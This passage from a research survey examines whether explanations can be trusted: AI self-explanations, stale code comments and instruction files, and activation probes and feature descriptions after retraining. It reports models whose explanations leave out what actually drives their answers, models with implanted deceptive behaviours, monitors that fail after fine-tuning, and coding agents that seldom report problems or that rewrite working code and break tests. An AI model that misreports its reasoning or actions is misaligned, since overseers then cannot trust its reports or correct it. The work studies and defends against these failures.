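With two possible answers, the shifts in these examples are 0.02 and 0.48. The new score is the correlation, over many edits, between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Repeating the input no longer improves the score, because an explanation that does this mentions important and unimportant words alike. Llama 2 70B had its lowest failure rate in the original test (24%) on a set of common-sense questions, where its explanations tended to repeat the question, but the correlation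 was only 0.08. On the task of comparing two sentences, the failure rate was 29% and the correlation was 0.41. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies a similar idea to whole concepts, comparing how much each one affects the answer with how often the explanations imply that it does.

An unmentioned influence may therefore be harmless. If nationality lowered an applicant's chance of approval only from 51% to 49%, an explanation of that decision could reasonably leave it out. A regulator reviewing thousands of applications might still want to know about the effect.

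A passed test also covers only the details that the tester changed. Suppose she varies the loan applicant's income, age and occupation but not his American nationality. The model rejects him every time, so it passes the test. But it had cited his deficit as a reason, and it still rejects him when his income exceeds his expenses. This suggests that the deficit wasn't a reason, but doesn't prove it, because a decision can have two reasons that are each sufficient. It is therefore worth changing the details an explanation cites as well as those it omits.

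In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automate the search for prompt edits that change a model's behaviour. Their system, CHIVE, picks out unexpected responses, and an agent then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. An investigation costs about $1 to $2.

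An edit counts as important if it shifts the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and as unimportant if the shift is at most 15. Cases in between are discarded. These wide margins make sense because, with 30 responses to each version, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points.

### The same evidence for opposite verdicts

An explanation can also fail without any change to the input. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 explained why a hotel review was genuine and, separately, why it was fake. It cited the review's positive language both times, so that language can't explain why the model would choose one verdict over the other.

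Their measure computes how much an explanation raises the model's own confidence in its verdict over the opposite one. If the model gives its verdict probability p without the explanation and p′ with it,

score = log( p′ / (1 − p′) ) − log( p / (1 − p) ).

The score is the log-odds of the verdict when the model sees the explanation, minus the log-odds without it. If the model is 80% confident that a review is genuine, and its explanation raises this to 90%, the score is log 9 − log 4, or about 0.81. If confidence instead falls to 70%, the score is about −0.54. Zhao and Daumé call a score above 2 consistent and a score below 0 inconsistent.

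Zhao and Daumé tested three models on hotel and product reviews. The share of explanations that scored below 0, meaning they lowered the model's confidence in its verdict, was 62% for Yi-1.5, 75% for Llama 2 and 86% for Mistral. These figures probably exaggerate the problem. A drop in confidence from 99.9% to 99% scores −2.3, although the model still strongly favours its verdict. The models had also been trained to classify reviews from prompts without explanations, so any added text might have made them less certain. Adding irrelevant text of the same length would show how much of the drop came from what the explanations said. The scores also depended on the prompt's wording, and rank correlations between versions ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.55.

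Zhao and Daumé then trained the models to prefer their own higher-scoring explanations. The average score rose by 1.8 to 6.6 points but stayed below zero in three of the six combinations of model and dataset. The new explanations also worked better for teaching a second model to imitate the first model's verdicts, raising its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by 1.5 to 9.7 points.

But a consistent explanation can still be false. The loan model's explanations clearly support whichever decision it makes, so they would probably score well. The contradiction appears only when someone compares the two applicants.

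### When measures of faithfulness disagree

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested measures of whether a model's explanations are faithful. They made pairs of models that give the same answer for different known reasons. In one pair, they edited the first model's knowledge so that Berlin is the capital of France, and the second's so that London is. Both should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but the true explanation for one is false for the other. A good measure should give a model's true explanation the higher score. All seven measures, including a counterfactual test with random insertions, often did no better than chance. Measures that gave a degree of faithfulness did better than those that gave only a pass or a fail.

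Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained models to score well on one measure of chain-of-thought faithfulness and checked whether their scores on others improved. Four of the measures each alter the chain of thought in one way (cutting it short, inserting a mistake, rephrasing its beginning or replacing it with filler) and test the effect on the answer. Training on one of these improved another in 96 of 144 comparisons. A fifth measure makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step of its reasoning and tests whether the answer changes. Training on this measure improved the others more reliably, in 47 of 55 comparisons.

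The loan model shows how such measures can give different results for the same model. It might do well on measures that alter its written reasoning, because its recommendation depends heavily on that reasoning. It fails the counterfactual test because the reasoning leaves out nationality. Both results would be correct, since measures that alter the reasoning test what the recommendation depends on, while the counterfactual test concerns what the reasoning depends on.

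### Whether self-explanations help predict behaviour

The most favourable evidence comes from action prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applies it to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted, with and without the explanation, its answer for a real patient who differed in one or two respects. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

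gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%.

However, most of this benefit does not depend on self-knowledge. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer, the gain was 88% to 95% as large. A sensible account of why any model might give that answer is evidently almost as useful. The remaining advantage of self-explanations, 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, was consistent across all five model families.

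Some results were also worse than the average suggests. For 6% to 15% of the predictions in the published examples, all five readers were wrong after seeing the explanation. Gains were 43% on diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, on the principle, it said, of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so the men died in both versions.

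Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the harder task of predicting which edits would change the unexpected behaviours that CHIVE had found. Claude had the conversation and one of three tools for reading the activations of the model being studied, including a natural language autoencoder. Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone.

### Training models to describe themselves

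Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments as training data. They showed a model its own conversation and trained it to answer whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. Two Qwen models improved substantially, even on behaviours and kinds of prompt absent from the training data. They became about as accurate as Opus 4.8, which read the same conversation as an outside observer. A model trained on the same data about a different model did just as well, so the models seem to learn facts about behaviour rather than a way to examine their own internal workings.

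Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The larger model (397 billion parameters) became better at recognising when a planted hint had determined its answer, with accuracy rising from 59% to 68%, but the smaller one did not. On the unexpected behaviours, the trained explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Gains with planted hints also do not always carry over to other settings. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points with hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

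The loan study suggests another approach, training on models whose hidden rules are already known. Anthropic fine-tuned many copies of a model to have different known behaviours, then trained a single small add-on that makes each copy describe its own. With the add-on, a copy that played a deceptive car mechanic would report that it downplayed safety problems. The add-on achieved the best results so far on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted behaviours unlike those in the add-on's training. An overseer would also need to know how often the add-on makes a model report something it doesn't do.

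Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that when training a model to explain itself also changes its behaviour, its explanations can change to match. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change without a certain cue, such as a hint, using explanations that were correct for its behaviour before the training. Where its old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model described the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals.

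This worked only when the training also penalised the model for drifting far from its original behaviour. Without the penalty, its explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. In a separate experiment with hints, the effect appeared when at least about 70% of the training explanations were true of the model at the time, and collapsed at 60%. When the researchers mixed in other training that changed the model's behaviour further, its explanations changed too, even without new examples of correct explanations. Each model learned to explain only one kind of cue, so the result doesn't show that a model would report a change nobody had asked about.

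## Finding explanations that a later change has made false

An explanation that passed every test can become false when someone changes the artifact. A just-in-time check looks for this by comparing the explanation with both the old artifact and the new one. Panthaplackel and colleagues, who named this kind of check, measured how much the old code helps by building just-in-time and post hoc versions of the same neural network for Java comments and comparing them.

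The just-in-time version reads the change as a sequence of labelled edits. In one example, the sequence keeps most of a method, replaces `String` with `PropertyKey` and inserts a call to `toString()`. The post hoc version reads only the new method. These are the scores on 300 hand-checked examples, half of them inconsistent:

| Check | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post hoc network | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
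| Simple rule: flag a comment that shares a word with the deleted code | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Just-in-time network | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Just-in-time network with extra hand-chosen clues | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The simple rule did better than the post hoc network, even though it needs no training. If a comment was true before an edit, the edited code is the obvious place to look for a contradiction. But a change to another method that the commented method calls can also make the comment false, and a check limited to the commented method's own code won't catch that.

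Detection also makes automatic repair safer. An earlier system that tried to rewrite the comment after every code change matched the developer's version in only 26% of cases. Leaving every comment unchanged would have matched in 50%, since half needed no change. When the system rewrote only the comments the detector flagged, it matched in up to 62%.

### Separating what an edit removed from what it added

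CARL-CCI, the method in *Larger Is Not Always Better* (Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen, 2025), splits each change further. It labels each edit, in order, as a replacement, deletion or addition, and collects all the removed code in one list and all the new code in another. The model's input is both lists, the comment and the full sequence of edits. If the comment relates to the removed code but not to the new code, it is probably outdated. For example, one comment still mentions `HttpServletRequest` after an edit has replaced that type with `AtmosphereRequest`. A comment that relates to neither list probably still holds. The stated rule doesn't cover comments that relate to both lists or only to the new code, so those cases depend on the trained classifier.

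On a cleaned version of the data from Panthaplackel and colleagues, CARL-CCI reached an F1 of 0.934 with about 110 million parameters. Qwen2.5-Coder, the best of three code models with roughly seven billion parameters, reached 0.885 after training on the same data. Without the labelled split, CARL-CCI's score fell to 0.902, so the split accounts for about two-thirds of its lead. The rest may be partly due to differences in training, because Nguyen and colleagues adjusted all of the small model's weights but compressed the large models and trained only small add-ons to them.

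These scores come from balanced data, but most code changes don't make a comment false. CARL-CCI's recall was about 0.93 and its specificity about 0.94. At those rates, if one change in ten made a comment false, CARL-CCI's precision would be about 64%.

### Do outdated comments lead to bugs?

Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing*, looked for a link between outdated comments and bugs in the history of Apache software projects. They used a standard algorithm to trace bug fixes back to the changes that had introduced the bugs. For comparison, they took an equal number of changes that had introduced no bugs. They then had a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 judge which edits to the same methods in the seven days before each change had left a comment outdated.

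The odds of a bug-introducing change were about 1.5 times as high after edits that left a comment outdated as after edits that did not. If 10% of changes would otherwise introduce a bug, this would raise the share to about 14%. The link was weaker over 14 days than over seven.

The design can't show that the outdated comments caused the bugs. A developer who reads an outdated comment may well make a mistake, but a rushed week of work could produce both outdated comments and bugs. The weakening over time is consistent with either explanation.

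### Coding agents with outdated instructions

Experiments with coding agents can isolate the effect of outdated text, because the same agent can do the same task with different instructions. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took one outdated instruction from each of three real projects. Each instruction had been correct until somebody moved the code. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 then fixed small bugs in 732 runs, with the instruction left stale, corrected or removed.

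| Stale instruction | Runs that used the old path | Whether the tasks led there |
|---|---|---|
| A command for running a group of tests | 78 of 80 | Those tests checked every fix |
| A procedure that places new code in a certain folder | 55 of 80 | Agents sometimes had to find the code that had been in that folder |
| The location of a file | 0 of 84 | No task needed the file |

The zero is not evidence that the agents recognised the location as outdated, because the researchers chose those tasks as a contrast, with bugs close to the missing file but never in it. The bug report either named the faulty file or led the agent to list the folder or run the tests, so the agent found the right file within two tool calls. The procedure shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Agents used its old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report was vague, and in 16 of 40 when the report named the faulty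 function.

Agents fixed the bug in 79 of 80 runs with the stale test command and in 79 of 80 with the corrected one, so the success rate alone would show no harm. But Sonnet typically needed 7.8 tool calls with the stale command, compared with 5.8 with the corrected one. The test folder no longer existed, so the stale command ran no tests, but the agents passed its output through a program that shortens it, and the system then reported success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check of the finished fix ran no tests.

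The agents usually recovered within a few calls, but they reported the problem at the end of only 21 of the 133 runs that used an old path. No agent corrected the instruction file in any run, so the next session would start with the same error. Deleting the instruction worked less well than correcting it. Agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs after the procedure was deleted, and Sonnet needed as many calls without the test command as with the outdated command.

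Outdated conventions, unlike missing folders, produce no error message. Xu and Wu (2026) studied such conventions in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. They built 40 small Python projects in which, for example, the instruction file asks for `print` while all the existing code uses `logging`. Claude Code and Codex CLI each added a feature to every project. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%.

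Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. According to Xu and Wu, the models follow the file over the code because the file arrives as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of them.

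One remedy is a sentence in the user's instruction file saying that, if documentation and code disagree, the agent should "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and report each inconsistency. With this sentence, 91.4% of choices followed the code, no agent rewrote working code, and the tests passed in every run.

In all 40 projects, though, the file was out of date rather than the code. A file can also disagree with the code on purpose, like the rule against importing MUI, and an agent with the added sentence might keep importing MUI. The sentence works better for text that describes the code than for text that sets a goal. Explanations of policies are descriptions, so the same priority makes sense for them. If recent records of when the robot stopped contradict an old explanation in its instructions, an agent that plans warehouse shifts should trust the records.

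### When the change is a new set of weights

Retraining a policy leaves no readable edit to compare with the explanation. An overseer can compute exactly how the weights changed and still not know whether a robot using the policy stops for people. The evidence on whether descriptions of components stay accurate after retraining is mostly indirect, because researchers have usually measured how a model's activations change instead of scoring the old descriptions again.

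How much fine-tuning appears to change a model's activations depends on the measure. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the small model Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and compared its activations before and after training by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The similarity of the raw activations stayed at 0.96 or above. When a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model split the activations into features, the similarity fell as low as 0.557 in a late layer. A feature in this autoencoder counts as inactive until it passes a threshold, so a small shift in the raw activations can probably switch many features on or off.

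A description can remain true even when the similarity is low. For example, if a feature responds to the same texts at half its former strength, "country names" may describe it as well as before. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) gives a more direct figure for descriptions based on output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the token that each neuron promoted most stayed the same after instruction tuning in 75.4% of cases. For the other quarter, a description based on the top token would need rechecking, although the new token may sometimes be a near-synonym of the old one.

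The largest test concerns probes, small classifiers that use a model's activations to detect things such as harmful requests. A probe is in effect a direction with a label, so it can go wrong in the same way as a feature with a description. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, froze them and tested them after 12 kinds of update, giving 2,520 cases. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% and left about one probe in seven with an AUC below 0.70. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast, with losses of roughly 8 to 10 percentage points on one small model after fine-tuning.

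Most of the information was still in the updated models but was represented differently. New probes trained on those models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though the standard was fairly lenient, since recovering half the lost performance counted as a repair.

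One could only partly guess from the training which probes would fail. Privacy probes lost 0.05 or more in 57% of cases, and training on privacy tasks harmed them most. But refusal probes lost that much in only 8% of cases, even though some updates had trained the models to refuse.

Updating the sparse autoencoder along with the model may seem to solve the problem, but it can leave old labels on changed features. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, explain why with a simplified, linear autoencoder. Suppose one feature has strength a when a person is ahead of the robot and another has strength b when a person is behind. The updated autoencoder could replace them with

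a′ = (a + b)/√2 and b′ = (a − b)/√2.

The original values can be recovered exactly from a′ and b′, so the autoencoder reconstructs the activations as well as before. But a′ is now 0.71 whether a person is ahead or behind, so the label "person ahead" is false if a′ keeps it.

Real sparse autoencoders are trained to keep few features active, which discourages this kind of mixing but doesn't seem to prevent it. Gupte and colleagues trained models for five rounds, each time on text written by the previous round's model, and compared them with models trained on the same amount of real text. Fine-tuning the autoencoder largely restored its reconstructions. In the small model Pythia-160M, classifiers that used all the features also recovered, but those that used only the best one, two or five features still did worse than in the comparison model. The results for a larger model varied by layer. Training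 on a model's own output is unusual, so these experiments don't show how much damage ordinary fine-tuning would do.

Developers can also limit the drift during training. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) penalises an image model for adding or removing features. The fine-tuned model kept more of the original features than one trained with a standard penalty on change. In one case, it corrected its label for a pirate ship by strengthening an existing "pirate ship" feature and weakening the "schooner" feature.

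### Putting the difference between two versions into words

Model diffing means comparing two versions of a model to find out what changed. The simplest methods compare the models' outputs. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite using one method based on a language model and another based on sparse-autoencoder features. Both methods detected that the newer version used more tables. The language-model method described the tables as a way to present organised information, while the feature method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. A direct count confirmed the increase in tables, from 0.7% to 13.9%. An old explanation that the model rarely uses tables would now be false.

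A *crosscoder* looks for differences inside the models. It is a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes both models with one set of features, but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) gives the usual measure of where feature i belongs:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ(old)‖ / (‖dᵢ(old)‖ + ‖dᵢ(new)‖),

where ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the feature's direction in that model. A value near 1 suggests that only the old model has the feature, 0.5 that both have it, and 0 that it is new.

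Features that appear to be new need checking, though. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that artifacts of the method affected most features that one common type of crosscoder assigned only to a chat model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) instead reserves some features for each model by forcing their length in the other model to zero. This separation is exact by design, so it can't by itself prove that the other model lacks the concept.

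In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) generate plain-English descriptions of the difference between two versions of a model. They run the same text through both versions, subtract the old activations from the new, and give the difference to a natural language autoencoder trained on the original model. They mainly tested this on models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, 20 for each of four original models. The descriptions named the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models, even on prompts unrelated to it. One secret word was "book", which the autoencoder mentioned often for all the models, so its success on that word means little.

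The method did less well with broader changes. A language-model agent used the descriptions to work out what had changed in three models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. Its answers averaged 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.80 when the agent could only question the models and 3.55 with an older diffing method. The descriptions tended to begin with the style of the text and mention the harmful topic only in passing.

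The autoencoder can also go out of date. It reconstructed the activations of most lightly fine-tuned models about as well as those of the original, though it did noticeably worse on the largest model. It was unusable on a version that had been heavily further trained on code. An overseer should test how well such a tool reconstructs the new model's activations before reading its explanations.

Model diffing doesn't establish which of the old explanations are now false. It can suggest which ones to test first.

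### Rerunning the old tests on the new version

An overseer could adapt a simple warning system from ordinary software. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a 108,000-line simulation that Claude Code wrote with the help of 34 specification documents. At least twice, an outdated document led an agent to write code that conflicted with recent changes. In one case, the code calculated combat damage through a system that the project had replaced. It looked correct, and the error appeared only in testing.

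To catch such cases, Vasilopoulos wrote a script that maps each part of the program to its files. At the start of a session, the script reads the recent changes and warns the agent if a part's files have changed but its document has not. It checks only timing, so it will flag harmless edits, and fixing a typo in the document would presumably stop the warning. Vasilopoulos gives no error rates. Keeping the documents current took about one to two hours a week in total.

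Such a map can't link an explanation to particular weights. Retraining may change all of them, and the script would then flag every explanation. A practical substitute is to link each explanation to tests:

1. Store the explanation with the exact version of the policy, the tests behind it, their results and the tolerance for exceptions.
2. When a new version arrives, run both versions on the same situations and record where their actions differ.
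3. Start with the explanations that cover the situations where actions differ most.
4. Rerun their tests on the new version, add some new ones, and renew, correct or withdraw each explanation.

For example, the warehouse robot's corrected explanation might be "The robot stops when a person ahead is within two metres", and its owner might then retrain it to deliver faster. If the old and new versions act differently in 1% of situations with an empty aisle but in 12% with a person ahead, the explanation about people ahead should be retested first. The test may show that the robot now stops at 1.5 metres. An improvement can also make an explanation false. If the retrained robot also stops for people behind it, "The robot stops only for people ahead" is no longer true.

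The comparison in step 2 also sets a limit on how bad an explanation can have become. The new version can violate it only where the old version did or where the two act differently, so

new violation rate ≤ old violation rate + share of situations with different actions.

If the old version of the robot violated its explanation in 1% of situations of a certain kind, and the new version acts differently in 2% of them, the new version violates the explanation in at most 3%. With a tolerance of 5%, the explanation passes without anyone grading the new runs. All three rates must come from the same situations, which should include some from the new version's own runs, because it may reach positions that the old one never did.

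The retrained robot may stop for the same people as before but for a different reason. Claims about causes and descriptions of components therefore need their own tests after every retraining, even when the robot's behaviour has not changed.

When a model changes, a tester rechecking a feature description can keep her earlier judgments about which texts fit it, because whether a text fits "country names" doesn't depend on the model. For those texts, she only needs to measure the activations again. She should also add texts that activate the feature in the new model, since the old set may not include them.

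Some evidence suggests that testers can choose well which components to recheck first. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Qwen model on mathematics mainly shifted a small subset of its features. Duan trained a program to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before testing the updated model. When testers could recheck only 30% of the probes, following the program's ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than using a lookup table of past averages or choosing at random.

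Some explanations outside the priority group will also have become false, so the tester should check a random sample of the remaining explanations too. If she samples 100 and all of them pass, and the tests are reliable, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the remaining explanations are false.

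## How the test sets are built and what their scores show

To measure how often a check is wrong, researchers need explanations already known to be true or false. They get the false ones in four main ways: inferring them from the edit history of software, writing errors into sound text, collecting mistakes that developers have confirmed, and building artifacts whose behaviour they know in advance. Each method can leave a pattern in the data. A detector that learns the pattern can score well without comparing the explanation with the artifact, but it won't score as well on other data.

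### Labels inferred from edits

Panthaplackel and colleagues labelled a Java comment inconsistent if the developer had rewritten it. Developers sometimes rewrite comments that are still accurate, or fail to rewrite ones that an edit has made false, so the researchers filtered the data. For comments about a method's inputs, for example, they kept only edits that changed the name or type of an input. One of them then checked a sample by hand and found problems with 26% to 28% of the examples labelled inconsistent and 8% to 12% of those labelled consistent.

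*CCISolver* applied a stricter standard to 600 of the examples labelled inconsistent and judged 274 of the labels (46%) wrong. In 219 of the 274, the developer had only added or removed information, for example by changing "Removes the account with the primary key from the database" to "Removes the account from the database". In the other 55, the developer had corrected a typing error, changed a capital letter or reworded the text.

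Part of the gap between 27% and 46% probably arises because readers can differ on when an omission counts as an inconsistency. One of the team's examples of a real inconsistency is a comment about searching "a class and its superclasses", to which the developer added "or interfaces". That edit also only adds information. The team counted it because the code had started to keep track of interfaces, but another careful reader might not have.

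A detector trained on these labels partly learns which comments developers tend to rewrite. It can also learn shortcuts. For comments about inputs, a rule that checks only whether the comment begins with the name of a current input was right on 94% of the hand-checked sample, and the best neural network on 96%. The rule scores well because the filter tends to select edits that rename an input and leave the old name in the comment. It would pass a comment that names the right input but describes it wrongly. Summary comments have no such fixed format, and on those a rule based on shared words was right 72% of the time and the best network 90%.

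CCISolver introduces a cleaner set, CCIBench, to get rid of the bad labels. After duplicates and trivial edits were removed, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B voted on whether each remaining comment contradicted the code. An example labelled inconsistent stayed in only if at least two of the three models agreed with the label. CCIBench has 22,360 examples, and half of its test examples are inconsistent. In a smaller validated set of 300, inconsistent cases needed a unanimous vote, and two people confirmed the labels.

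The vote removes many wrong labels, but it also removes any real error too subtle for two of the three models to detect. Every detector scored higher on CCIBench than on the original data, but the models that voted did not gain unusually much. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.77 to 0.83, while one of the older networks rose from 0.80 to 0.87. When tested as a detector, GPT-4o flagged only 75% of the inconsistent cases in the validated set, although it had voted to call every one of them inconsistent. The voting and test prompts differed, which may explain the discrepancy.

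CCISolver's detector reached an F1 of 0.895 on CCIBench, compared with 0.887 for a version of C4RLLaMA rebuilt on a newer model. Its lead in accuracy was about 16 examples out of 2,130. This could easily be luck, especially since the team also compared several settings on the same test set and their default came out best. Training on new examples written by GPT-4o does seem to help. In each round, GPT-4o writes examples that resemble a tenth of those the detector has just got wrong. Ten rounds raised F1 from 0.866 to 0.895.

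### The same detectors at a realistic base rate

Balanced test sets hide the false alarms that a detector would raise in practice. CUP2, another set of Java comments with labels inferred from edits, has a test portion that nobody balanced. Only 7,359 of its 385,258 examples (1.9%) count as inconsistent. Researchers at Nanjing University cleaned the data and corrected the labels of 1,000 examples by hand, half of them inconsistent. Radmanesh and colleagues report scores on both:

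| Detector | Precision, checked sample | Recall, checked sample | Precision, full set | Recall, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraco, a set of rules for renamed items | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Random forest with hand-chosen clues | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| OCD, a neural network | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

(The table leaves out two more networks, because their published scores on the full set are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error.)

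Precision falls across the first three rows, as expected from the base rate. Some of the apparent false alarms on the full set may be real errors that the developers missed, since nobody checked most of those labels.

GPT-3.5's precision of 0.91 on the full set is hard to believe. On the checked sample, it wrongly flagged about 25 of the 500 sound comments, or 5%. At that rate, with a recall of 0.83 and a base rate of 1.9%, its precision would be about 0.25. To reach 0.91, it would have had to flag only about 0.2% of the sound comments in the full set. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the gap, because they would normally make precision look worse.

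This also affects the link that Radmanesh and colleagues found between outdated comments and bugs, because they used GPT-3.5 to label comments as outdated. It labeled 5.8% of the records outdated, barely more than its false-alarm rate on the checked sample. The two tasks used different prompts, so that rate may not carry over, but a large share of those labels could be wrong. If the false alarms were random, the true link would be stronger than the reported one. If they tended to fall on long, complicated methods, which probably have more bugs anyway, they alone could have produced the link.

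### Errors inserted on purpose

Researchers who build a test set by planting errors know where each error is and what type it is. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) plants errors in commit messages, the short notes developers attach to code changes. Claude Sonnet 4 made the errors by altering real messages, each in one of seven ways, such as naming the wrong file or giving the wrong purpose. To check each altered message, Claude wrote its own message from the code change. The altered message stayed in the set only if Claude's message agreed with the original and disagreed with the altered one. The final set has 19,967 inconsistent and 32,160 consistent messages. In a hand check of 700 altered messages, 694 were inconsistent.

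They tested six open models. These are the shares of altered messages that four of them flagged, in percent:

| What Claude altered | Kimi-K2 | gpt-oss-20B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added a change that never happened | 94 | 96 | 84 | 17 |
| Component | 92 | 88 | 77 | 23 |
| File path | 91 | 90 | 79 | 32 |
| Left out an important change | 85 | 81 | 73 | 26 |
| Function name | 82 | 83 | 66 | 18 |
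| Operation, such as "add" for "remove" | 82 | 75 | 74 | 26 |
| Purpose | 67 | 52 | 50 | 16 |
| *Nothing (false alarms)* | 17 | 11 | 11 | 12 |

On average, the six models caught 64% of inconsistent messages and passed 86% of consistent ones. The paper swaps these figures and concludes that the models are better at recognising inconsistent messages. But its detection rates for each error type, weighted by how common the type is, give the 64% figure for inconsistent messages. The correction also changes the paper's result for step-by-step reasoning, which raised the share of errors Kimi-K2 caught from 85% to 92% and its false alarm rate from 17% to 22%.

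Wrongly stated purposes are hard to catch because the code change often doesn't show why it was made. In one example, a developer deleted a line used for debugging. The altered message said that this would improve monitoring, when the real aim was to fix a bug. No prompting method led to a correct answer, and a human reader with only the deleted line probably couldn't have done better. The equivalent for policies is an explanation that gives the wrong cause for an action the policy took.

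In the test set with inserted errors, Claude wrote all the false messages and people wrote all the true ones, so a detector trained on it could learn to recognise Claude's style. Giving the detector the messages without the code would show whether it still did better than chance. It would be better to have Claude reword the true messages too. Claude's check also discarded 60% of the altered messages, probably including some with errors that Claude couldn't detect. The remaining errors are likely to be easier to detect than accidental ones.

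### Errors that developers confirmed

Errors that developers have acknowledged and fixed avoid both problems, since they arose naturally and someone who knew the code agreed that they were wrong. But there are few of them. Radmanesh and colleagues mention that Tan and colleagues (iComment) found 62 FreeBSD bug reports about outdated or confusing comments. CASCADE's 71 usable methods came from a search through more than 4,000 changes.

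These sets also contain only errors that somebody noticed, which favours errors that were obvious or caused trouble. If a detector found the errors, as with the hand-labelled pairs that Shi and colleagues drew from DCIChecker's verdicts, the set will have too few of the errors that detector tends to miss. When the true examples are corrected versions of the false ones, a detector might also learn that corrected text is longer or more careful.

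### Components with known answers

Nobody has a complete list of what the neurons in a real network do, so some researchers build functions with known structure as substitutes. *FIND* (2023) is a collection of these functions. A system under test chooses inputs, such as the names of countries, sees the outputs and writes a description of the function. A grader can compare the description with the correct one or use it to predict the function's outputs. The paper concluded that methods based on the language models of 2023 were unlikely to automate even high-level interpretability reliably.

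The answers in such a set are certain, but the set includes only functions that a person thought of and could put into words. A system could do well by guessing what sort of function researchers tend to write. Real features can be messier, and the experts who used DECODE classed many of them as noise.

*CoSy* (2024) tests descriptions of neurons in image models when no correct description is known. It generates images from the description and compares the neuron's activation on them with its activation on photographs of random things. One of its two scores is the chance that a generated image activates the neuron more than a photograph does. The other, as *LINE* (2026) describes it, is the difference between the neuron's average activations on the two sets of images, divided by the standard deviation of its activations on the photographs.

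If a neuron responds to the look of generated images, any description will score well on it. Generating images from a different neuron's description would expose this, because the score would stay high when it should fall. LINE, in which a language model revises a neuron's description over several rounds, also tests candidate descriptions on generated images. CoSy may therefore give LINE an advantage over methods that use only photographs.

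### A high score without reading the explanation

A test can reveal its answers even when every label is correct. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found this problem in stored results from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features with their descriptions and scores. The scores come from fuzzing, the test in which a language model judges marked tokens. The marks are on tokens that activate the feature in the positive examples, and on arbitrary tokens in the negative examples, where the feature is inactive.

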